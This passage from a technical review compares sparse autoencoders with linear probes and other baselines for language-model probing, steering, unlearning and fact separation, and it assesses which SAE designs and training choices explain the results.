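The quiver itself may put SAEs at a disadvantage, because each of the six extra probes adds another chance for a misleading validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues accepted that this could hurt, but SAEs also did worse when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline. Other choices slightly favoured SAEs. The researchers used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, and they broke ties on validation data in favour of the SAE probe.

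For Llama 3.1 8B, Kantamneni and colleagues used one TopK SAE with about 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. Under standard conditions, probes trained on this SAE were no better than the baselines, although they did well on a few datasets, which had not happened with Gemma. They also gave no improvement when data was scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were noisy. The team did not repeat the shifted-data test on Llama, so the finding that SAE probes transfer badly to unfamiliar text comes only from JumpReLU SAEs.

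Individual latents were more useful for finding faults in the datasets. One latent activated on ungrammatical text, and its activations often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models labelled 1,000 CoLA sentences, their majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. However, the sentences where the regression's predictions most confidently contradicted the labels were also mostly mislabelled, so finding the problem did not require an SAE.

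Smith and colleagues similarly found that a latent for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, which presumably made the linear probe more robust too. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how SAEs help find flaws in the data.

### Concept detection and steering

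Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways of detecting concepts in a model and steering its output. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which they considered the best available for these models. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. This should have helped the SAEs, since each concept supposedly had a latent that represented it.

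For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. The test examples included hard cases, in which a word related to the concept appears with a different meaning. The basic SAE method detected each concept using the latent whose description had supplied that concept. A second version used the labelled training examples to choose the latent that detected the concept best.

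In the steering test, each method added a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each method, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

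Averaged over both models and all four layers, the main results were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns a direction from labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier using only word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
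| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

In detection, SAEs scored lower mostly because of how the latent was chosen. Using labelled examples to choose it closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the difference in means. But the SAE then needed the same labelled examples as the other methods, and it scored only slightly higher than the word-counting classifier (0.917 against 0.914). Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to the automatic descriptions of latents, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

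The steering result is less specific to SAEs. Prompting steered far better than nearly every method that edits activations. Of these methods, only ReFT-r1 and the difference in means beat the SAEs. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAEs. Choosing latents with labels did not improve steering. However, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) raised the SAE score close to LoRA's on the same benchmark by using a different supervised procedure to select and label latents.

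Wu and colleagues' setup also excluded TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. It computes each latent's activation using only that latent's encoder weights and offset. This works for JumpReLU but not for TopK, where the activation also depends on the other latents. A BatchTopK SAE that has switched to a fixed threshold after training seems compatible with the setup, but they did not test one.

### Unlearning

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They measured success with the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options.

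Their baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which finetunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while keeping those on ordinary text much the same. The SAE method leaves the weights unchanged. It selects latents that are often active on hazardous text but active on less than about 1% of ordinary tokens. Whenever one of these latents activates, the method sets its activation to a fixed negative value.

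An experiment with one latent shows why the value has to be negative. The latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection, and its highest activation on the test questions was about 11. With the latent set to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly, with more than 99% confidence. Setting it to around −20 made the model just as confident in a wrong answer and only slightly worsened its predictions on ordinary text.

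The main comparison with RMU used Gemma 2 2B and a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope with about 16,000 latents. The two methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and American history more than RMU did, but seemed to damage the prediction of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAE training or the intervention method would have to change a great deal before the approach could succeed. This result is milder than the failure on harmful requests, and whether it counts as a failure depends partly on which side effect matters more.

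The experiment on the evolution latent used a different SAE, which the researchers had trained themselves on the older Gemma 2B. The paper does not name the SAE's activation function or penalty, but it says the training resembled that of Templeton and colleagues, whose SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty, so this one was probably first-generation. In a further test, the researchers kept the selected latents as triggers but replaced their decoder directions with those of random latents. Unlearning became much less effective with the Gemma Scope SAE but worked just as well with the older SAE, which suggests that the intervention with the older SAE may have disrupted the model without targeting biology in particular. The models differed too, so the contrast can't be attributed to the SAE design.

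Work on the method has continued, for example in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

### Separating facts in GPT-2 small

The clearest negative evidence about first-generation SAEs comes from Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They asked whether SAE latents for GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, separate the country a city is in from the continent it is in.

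Their method swaps part of the model's internal state between two prompts. Suppose the model is processing "Paris" and the researchers set the latents for "country" to their values for "Tokyo". If those latents carry only the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The researchers trained a mask to select the best latents for each fact, using pairs drawn from 40 cities. The score averages two accuracies, one for the fact that should change and one for the fact that should stay the same. Leaving the model alone would score roughly 50%, since one fact would be right and the other wrong.

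They compared four public SAEs with two other ways of dividing up the activations. The baseline was the individual entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons. The upper reference point was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn directions for exactly this task. At the two layers for which the paper gives full results, the scores were:

| What the researchers swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
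|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94–96% | 94–96% |
| Neurons | 71–72% | 72–73% |
| TopK SAE from OpenAI | 73% | 70% |
| First-generation SAE by Joseph Bloom | 43–45% | 62–64% |
| Two end-to-end SAEs from Apollo Research | 52–59% | 39–44% |

The end-to-end SAEs have the standard ReLU encoder, but they are also trained to preserve the language model's output. They and the first-generation SAE scored well below the neurons, and at layer 1 the first-generation SAE scored lower than an untouched model would. Reconstruction caused much of that damage. Even without a swap, replacing the layer-1 activations with this SAE's reconstruction left the model with only about half of its knowledge of the cities, compared with 95% for the TopK SAE.

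These results partly support the complaint that critics tested an outdated design, and Chaudhary and Geiger themselves noted that results seemed to improve as SAEs did. But three different groups trained the SAEs, so the comparison is not controlled. The better design, the TopK SAE, still only matched the neurons, which require no extra training, and scored more than 20 points below DAS. DAS had the advantage of labels, but its score shows that directions separating the two facts exist, and the TopK SAE did not provide them.

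### The results by design

| Study | Task | Model | SAE design | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful requests | Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | Linear probe | Baseline about 0.999 on OOD data; sparse probes distinctly worse |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 classification tasks | Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | Five probing methods | SAE probe chosen on 14 tasks; average fell slightly |
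| Kantamneni and colleagues | The same tasks, without shifted data | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | Five probing methods | No improvement |
| Wu and colleagues | Detecting concepts | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | JumpReLU | Difference in means | 0.695 against 0.942, or 0.917 with labels |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | JumpReLU | Prompting; difference in means | 0.165 against 0.894 and 0.239 |
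| Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | RMU | Similar unlearning; more damage to unrelated answers |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Separating facts | GPT-2 small | TopK | Neurons | About equal |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Separating facts | GPT-2 small | ReLU with L1 | Neurons | Well below |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Separating facts | GPT-2 small | ReLU, end-to-end training | Neurons | Well below |

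None of the negative results on probing, concept detection or steering came from first-generation SAEs, and neither did the main result on unlearning, so the objection that only the first generation was tested doesn't apply to them. It applies only to the ReLU rows for GPT-2 small and, probably, to the supporting experiments on the older Gemma 2B.

The researchers are also unlikely to have misused these designs through lack of understanding. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, first author of the JumpReLU paper, co-wrote both DeepMind's post and the study of 113 datasets. Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote DeepMind's post, worked on the unlearning paper. This overlap also makes the five studies less independent of one another than they may appear.

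A better reply is that the evidence is narrow. Every JumpReLU result in the table comes from Gemma Scope or from SAEs that DeepMind adapted from it. The studies used different layers and dictionary sizes, so a single bad SAE is unlikely to explain the results. But one team trained all of Gemma Scope, so a weakness in its training data or method could affect all four studies. There is less evidence on TopK SAEs. It comes from other groups and models, but covers only one SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and one family of SAEs on GPT-2 small, and includes no tests of steering, unlearning or transfer to unfamiliar data.

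The main tests also left out half of the eight designs released by the end of 2024: Gated, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka SAEs. Among these papers, only Kantamneni and colleagues tested those four, in a side comparison of all eight designs on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs are the most important omission, because they were designed to reduce absorption. None of the five studies tested transcoders. Smith and colleagues also had not extensively evaluated DeepMind's own frequency penalty on probing or steering, or tried combining it with a Matryoshka loss.

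## What happened when old and new variants took the same test?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that keep the task and the language model fixed and change only the SAE's design. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on their 113 classification tasks, and Karvonen and colleagues compared seven on the eight metrics of SAEBench. Newer designs did better on some measures, and Matryoshka SAEs had the largest lead. But an SAE can beat every older SAE and still lose to a linear probe, so the comparison with older SAEs and the comparison with probes need to be considered separately.

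### Eight designs on 113 probing tasks

For their side comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs that Karvonen's team had trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, and each design came in several versions with different L0 values. For each SAE, the researchers trained sparse probes with k = 16 on every dataset and averaged the test scores. They kept the best average for each design because comparisons at a single L0 were noisy.

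Scores rose slightly with release date, but the trend was not statistically significant and was considerably smaller than the differences among designs. Newer designs may also have done slightly better under harder conditions, such as scarce data and noisy labels.

A comparison of eight designs can detect only a very strong trend. Suppose we measure the trend by the correlation r between release date and score. The usual test computes

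t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of designs. With n = 8, t has to exceed 2.45 to reach p = 0.05, which means that r has to exceed about 0.71. Release date would then account for half of the variation in scores, since 0.71² is about 0.5. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would miss it roughly three times in four. The lack of a significant trend is therefore weak evidence that the designs did not improve.

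Release date is also only a rough proxy for what changed between designs. Most of the eight were meant to improve reconstruction, and only Matryoshka was meant to reduce absorption. If Matryoshka alone were better for probing, the trend across all eight could easily fail to show it. Training each design several times and comparing the designs directly would be a better test.

### Seven designs on SAEBench

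Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. Most of their analysis concerns Gemma 2 2B, but they also trained a set on the much smaller Pythia-160M. All the SAEs for a given model were trained on the same data in the same order, so this comparison is far better controlled than the one on GPT-2 small.

SAEBench has eight metrics. The last column gives the result for the larger SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, at the L0 values that researchers most often use:

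| Metric | What it measures | Matryoshka best at L0 of 40 to 200? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | No |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description predicts where a latent activates | No |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one or a few latents classify a known property | Yes |
| Absorption | How far specific latents have taken over a general feature | Yes |
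| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact and leaves others alone | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's probe | Yes |
| Unlearning | How much biology knowledge an edit removes while other subjects stay almost intact | No |

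The absorption metric extends the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues to also count partial absorption. On a token such as "short", it compares how much the main latents and other latents contribute to the "starts with S" direction. If the main latent contributes 3 units and the latent for "short" contributes 1, the absorption score on that token is 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25.

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue. In one case the classifier learns to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it relies partly on gender. The experimenters find the latents most closely tied to gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is

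(A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracies before and after the deletion, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these were 60%, 75% and 90%, the score would be 0.5, because the deletion would have closed half of the gap between A_before and A_ideal.

TPP uses several classes, such as five professions, with a separate probe for each. Deleting the latents for "dentist" should make the dentist probe less accurate without affecting the attorney probe. If the dentist probe loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the other probes lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.

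RAVEL uses the same kind of swap and score as Chaudhary and Geiger's test on GPT-2 small, but it covers more facts, such as the language people speak in a city and the field in which someone won a Nobel Prize.

Matryoshka SAEs beat the other designs by 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR, but their reconstruction was worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK. At L0 values below 100, they ranked fifth on reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, in that order, and ahead of p-annealing and then ReLU. P-annealing consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption but did worse on loss recovered. In these tests, better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably mean better results on the other measures.

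First-generation (ReLU) SAEs performed worst overall. They had the worst reconstruction, and every other design beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. The two exceptions were unlearning, where they did about as well as the others, and single-latent probing, where ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best scores of all. Probing scores fell within a narrow range, so that lead may not mean much, but the results don't support the idea that newer designs are generally better for probing.

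Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting or absorption caused the drop in SCR, because it persisted when they varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500. Deleting a fixed number, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, could otherwise have explained it.

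SAEBench found the same decline on absorption, SCR and TPP in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. Several of the negative results on probing came from dictionaries of that size, where Matryoshka SAEs might help most. SAEBench cannot confirm this because its own Matryoshka SAEs have at most 65,000 latents.

Image models show a related trade-off. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents to attributes that people had labelled in images, then tested the latents on pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents tended to respond less well to the change.

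Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that such a small model may represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for any SAE to isolate them. This is plausible, and if true, the larger model would be the better test. But without support from Pythia-160M, the case for Matryoshka in SAEBench rests largely on one layer of one model with 2 billion parameters.

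### How well the Matryoshka lead holds up

Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka led have since turned out to be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran each SAEBench evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for RAVEL and 3 to 6% for SCR. For TPP it was 16 to 39% when the test deleted only a few latents.

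These figures determine how much the scores of two SAEs must differ for us to tell the SAEs apart from one score each. The audit's threshold is about 3.93 standard deviations, which is the critical value of t for five runs (2.78) multiplied by √2 because both scores are noisy. On RAVEL, with a standard deviation of 0.001, a difference of 0.004 is enough. On TPP, the scores would have to differ by more than 60% of the average, even at the lower end of the range. Karvonen and colleagues compared designs over many values of L0, which should average out some of this noise.

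Averaging does not fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. Shi and colleagues report that SCR and TPP scores could fall as an SAE trained. On synthetic data, a dictionary made of true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. They recommend against using either metric. RAVEL passed their audit, which did not test absorption.

The audit also found that metrics often fail to separate similar SAEs. With three seeds, only 7 of 34 metric versions distinguished variants better than chance. Reconstruction error separated them best, but it is a proxy metric. Sparse probing on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled was the most reliable of the rest.

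In October 2026, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, published new results on those 113 tasks and on RAVEL. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five seeds for each configuration. They used two L0 settings at each dictionary size, and the table gives the better average of the two:

| Latents | Single-latent probing accuracy: BatchTopK | Single-latent probing accuracy: Matryoshka | RAVEL: BatchTopK | RAVEL: Matryoshka |
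|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| 65,000 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.737 |
| 131,000 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.739 |
| 524,000 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.743 |

The two designs' probing scores never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points, about as much as the scores varied between seeds. On RAVEL, Matryoshka was barely ahead at the smallest size and behind at the other three, whereas it had led in SAEBench.

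Differences in training might explain the reversal. Vafaii and colleagues used 50 million tokens instead of 500 million, and they first rescaled the activations so that every direction had equal variance. Their Matryoshka SAEs had at most three nested prefixes, while Bussmann and colleagues used five on the same model. The shorter training may matter less than it seems, at least for small dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues tracked TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents during training, and on many metrics these reached most of their final performance by 50 million tokens.

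Matryoshka's lead on absorption is therefore the best supported of its five leads. Bussmann and colleagues had also measured a large reduction in absorption. The lead on probing matters more for the negative results on classification, but it had almost disappeared in the retest.

### A change to the encoder

Vafaii and colleagues got a larger improvement by replacing a kind of encoder that the 2023 and 2024 designs had all kept. That encoder computes one weighted sum of the activation vector for each latent, and in most of those SAEs, this number alone determines the latent's activation after training. The paper analyzes a simplified case in which features are either on or off and the activations contain random noise. It proves that if a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum can always give the correct probability that the feature is present.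 The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that use a fixed threshold, but not TopK SAEs, where a latent is active only if its sum is among the largest.

The BeFOND method has no encoder. It estimates which latents are active and revises that estimate over several steps. When one latent accounts for part of the activation vector, latents with overlapping directions get less credit for that part. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns, so that a feature's rarity does not slow the training of its direction.

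With 524,000 latents, BeFOND reached a single-latent probing accuracy of 0.789, compared with 0.774 for Matryoshka. Its RAVEL score was 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. It also beat the Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE of the same size, which scored 0.774 on probing and 0.756 on RAVEL after training on 160 times as many tokens. The probing lead fell to about 0.3 percentage points when the probe could use five latents.

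These are the developers' own results on one layer of one model, and BeFOND's repeated steps take more compute to run. But the RAVEL gain is far larger than the variation between seeds. Because BeFOND is also a sparse dictionary, this suggests that some of the weakness of JumpReLU and BatchTopK on this test came from how they are built and trained. The main comparison includes only sparse dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether BeFOND would match a linear probe.

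### Better than older SAEs, or better than a baseline?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. They kept those tasks because they wanted the benchmark to cover many aspects of SAE quality, and because some of the tests are diagnostic. A high rank on SAEBench therefore means that an SAE did well compared with other SAEs.

Directions learned specifically for the RAVEL task scored 0.87 in a separate run, compared with 0.751 for the best BatchTopK average in the 2026 retest. If the two runs are comparable, BeFOND's 0.827 closes nearly two-thirds of that gap, while switching from BatchTopK to Matryoshka closes none of it. The learned directions had more adjustable parameters and trained for ten passes over the data instead of two. Both methods used labelled examples, which the SAE method needed to choose which latents to swap.

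An SCR score of 1 means that the repaired classifier is as accurate as one trained directly on the intended property. A design that raised the score from 0.30 to 0.40 would improve it by a third but still repair less than half of the damage.

On sparse probing, every SAE in the Gemma 2 2B comparison scored above 0.65, the score of a probe on the k most useful entries of the residual stream. SAEs also beat principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and their advantage grew as k rose from 1 to 5. These baselines are fair for testing whether an SAE gathers a property into a few units, but too weak for testing whether it helps detect harmful requests. A detector can use the whole activation vector, and an SAE that beats these baselines can easily lose to a probe on the whole vector.

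Chess gives an unusually clear example because the true state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 on models trained on the moves of board games. Gated SAEs scored higher on loss recovered than p-annealing SAEs, but the p-annealing SAEs represented the state of the board at least as well. For chess, the best SAEs scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents identify properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. On reconstructing the board from several latents, the best SAEs scored 0.85 and the probes again scored 0.98. The differences between SAE designs were small compared with the gap between the SAEs and the probes.

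A stronger baseline can also cancel an apparent gain. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that probes on SAE latents slightly outperformed probes on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why their own results differed. In their main experiments, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets, but those probes used just the last token of each text, while Anthropic's used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Anthropic's baseline likewise used the highest value of each entry in the raw activation vector, which works poorly because individual entries have no special meaning.

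When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled the latents in the same way on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of them. Pooling had raised the win rate about ninefold without any change to the SAE. They then gave the baseline access to the whole text too, using a probe that learns how much weight to put on each token. With the best version of each method chosen on validation data, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

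## Did the failures come from the architecture or from training and use?

An SAE's score on a practical task depends not only on its activation function and loss, but also on the training text, the target L0 and any rescaling of the activations. After training, it also depends on which latents researchers use and how they combine them over the tokens of a text. Changing these other choices has sometimes affected scores more than changing the activation function or loss. It has not yet brought SAEs level with the strongest baseline on the tasks they failed, and the tasks themselves are part of the problem.

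### Pooling over tokens

The pooling dispute shows how much the use of an SAE can matter, since pooling alone raised the SAE win rate of Kantamneni and colleagues from 2.2% to 19.6%. The stronger baseline that cut it to 8.7% scores a text as

Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

where xₜ is the activation vector at token t. Training learns both q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and v, which determines what the probe looks for there. Taking the maximum of each raw entry, as Anthropic's baseline did, allows neither. The Anthropic result also came from a single dataset, on biology-related misuse. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, asked readers to treat it like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

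Pooling would not have fixed the SAEs' poor results on harmful requests, since Smith and colleagues found it only slightly better than reading one fixed token. They suspect that the model gathers information about a request's harmfulness at the marker that ends the user's turn, which leaves little for pooling to add. They also expect a probe that learns how much weight to give each token to do well on their task.

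### Training on chat data

Smith and colleagues suspected that their own SAEs might never have formed latents for things specific to conversation because of the text used in training. DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model on that model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts and contained no replies written by the model.

The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data alone and also finetuned the existing ones on chat data. Both approaches worked about equally well, so it used finetuning, which was quicker. The best single latent then tracked harmful intent much more closely. In some cases it came close to the linear probe even on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, but overall about half of the gap remained.

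Several variations on the finetuning made no clear difference. Smith and colleagues reset some latents to random values, in case the existing ones were too fixed to learn anything new. They also added the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training text, which should have helped if a lack of relevant examples was still the main problem. They caution that their measurements may have been too noisy to reveal smaller effects.

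Finetuning on chat data improved the linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction much less. On the OOD set, this probe scored 0.048 AUROC below the probe on raw activations before finetuning and 0.039 below it afterward, so finetuning closed only about a fifth of the gap. On familiar test data the gap was tiny, and finetuning widened it slightly, from 0.0018 to 0.0024. Chat data therefore seems to have helped more with concentrating information about harmful intent in a few latents than with preserving that information.

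A design that reconstructs activations more accurately might preserve more of the information that a detector of harmful requests needs. This is not guaranteed, because the squared error gives no special weight to the directions that carry that information. If those directions account for little of the variance, an SAE can lose them with hardly any effect on its explained variance.

### An L0 set too low

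*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong latents. Most comparisons of designs treat L0 as a free choice and assume that lowering it only makes reconstruction less accurate.

Their smallest experiment has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, these latents took on a negative component instead. This is a form of feature hedging in which the SAE has enough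 latents but cannot activate enough of them at once.

A larger experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Reconstruction at a given L0, the main standard for the designs of mid-2024, would therefore have ranked the trained SAE above the correct one. Setting L0 too low corrupted every latent, but setting it too high, at 18, left many correct. JumpReLU SAEs followed broadly the same pattern.

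Real models offer no true features to check against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the latents' directions overlap:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

where dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions, so c rises sharply when L0 is far too low. In BatchTopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, that rise began just below an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing on the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues also peaked there. The measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one, since on one Gemma layer it was nearly flat over a wide range. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

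Retraining the same design with a higher L0 would correct this fault, but the fault explains only part of the negative evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues had noticed that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes. For their main comparisons on Gemma, they used the SAE with the largest L0 at each of three dictionary sizes, and the baselines still performed better. An L0 that was too low is a more plausible explanation for their results on shifted data, where the SAE had an L0 of 114, and on Llama, where L0 was 55, but the right value for those models and dictionary sizes is unknown.

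Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 also contributed to the poor steering results in AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Adding a mixed latent would push the model towards several concepts at once, including combinations that never occur, such as a token that means dog, cat, bird and fish together. A negative component in the latent might not correspond to any concept. This explanation is plausible, but they did not run a steering test.

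### Massive activations

Some language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens, often the first. Delisle and Tan found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that these values caused 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models to lie along a single direction.

When one direction dominates the variance, an SAE can explain nearly all of it and still reconstruct the other directions poorly. If the dominant direction holds 97% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 20% of the rest still explains 99.4% of the total, because the unexplained share is 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

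The dominant direction also affects which latents an SAE learns. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one latent that points along it, or with dozens that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK training does not favor either solution, so each run finds a different combination. Removing one of these latents disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that seemed most important had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

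First-generation SAEs mostly avoid this instability. A latent that points only partly along the dominant direction needs a larger activation to contribute the same amount, and the L1 penalty discourages large activations. In every model tested, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents recurred when the SAEs used ReLU and L1. Removing the L1 penalty fixed shrinkage but also removed this useful constraint. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all had the problem in the models whose dominant direction was strongest.

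To fix this without changing the SAE's design, Delisle and Tan subtracted the component along the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top latents that recurred rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%, and reconstruction of the remaining variance improved. For an existing SAE, leaving latents aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking was enough. They tested this by editing five highly ranked latents to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. In Pythia-1.4B the success rate rose from 0% to about 32% without retraining, though in GPT-2 and Qwen it stayed below 10%.

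These corrections matter for future work, but massive activations are a poor explanation for the negative results of 2024 and 2025. Most of those results came from Gemma 2, where the most important latents already recurred reliably. In the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, leaving out the dominant direction raises the typical unexplained share by only 2% to 5% of its value. The remedy also had little effect on sparse probing, changing average accuracy over four tasks by less than one percentage point in every model.

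### Choosing latents for steering

AxBench picked its latents by descriptions of what they detect. What a latent detects may differ from the effect of adding its direction to the activations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores the two separately.

Both scores start by passing a latent's decoder column straight to the model's output layer, which yields the 20 tokens that this direction most favours. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that also appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. They then take the best-ranked token from the list and compute

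P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is the token's probability, r its rank among all possible next tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it. The test needs no labelled examples of the concept.

High input and output scores rarely occur together. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect before the model broke down and began repeating "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Latents in early layers tend to have high input scores, while those in late layers tend to have high output scores.

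Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The other methods' scores are those that Wu and colleagues had reported:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
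| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

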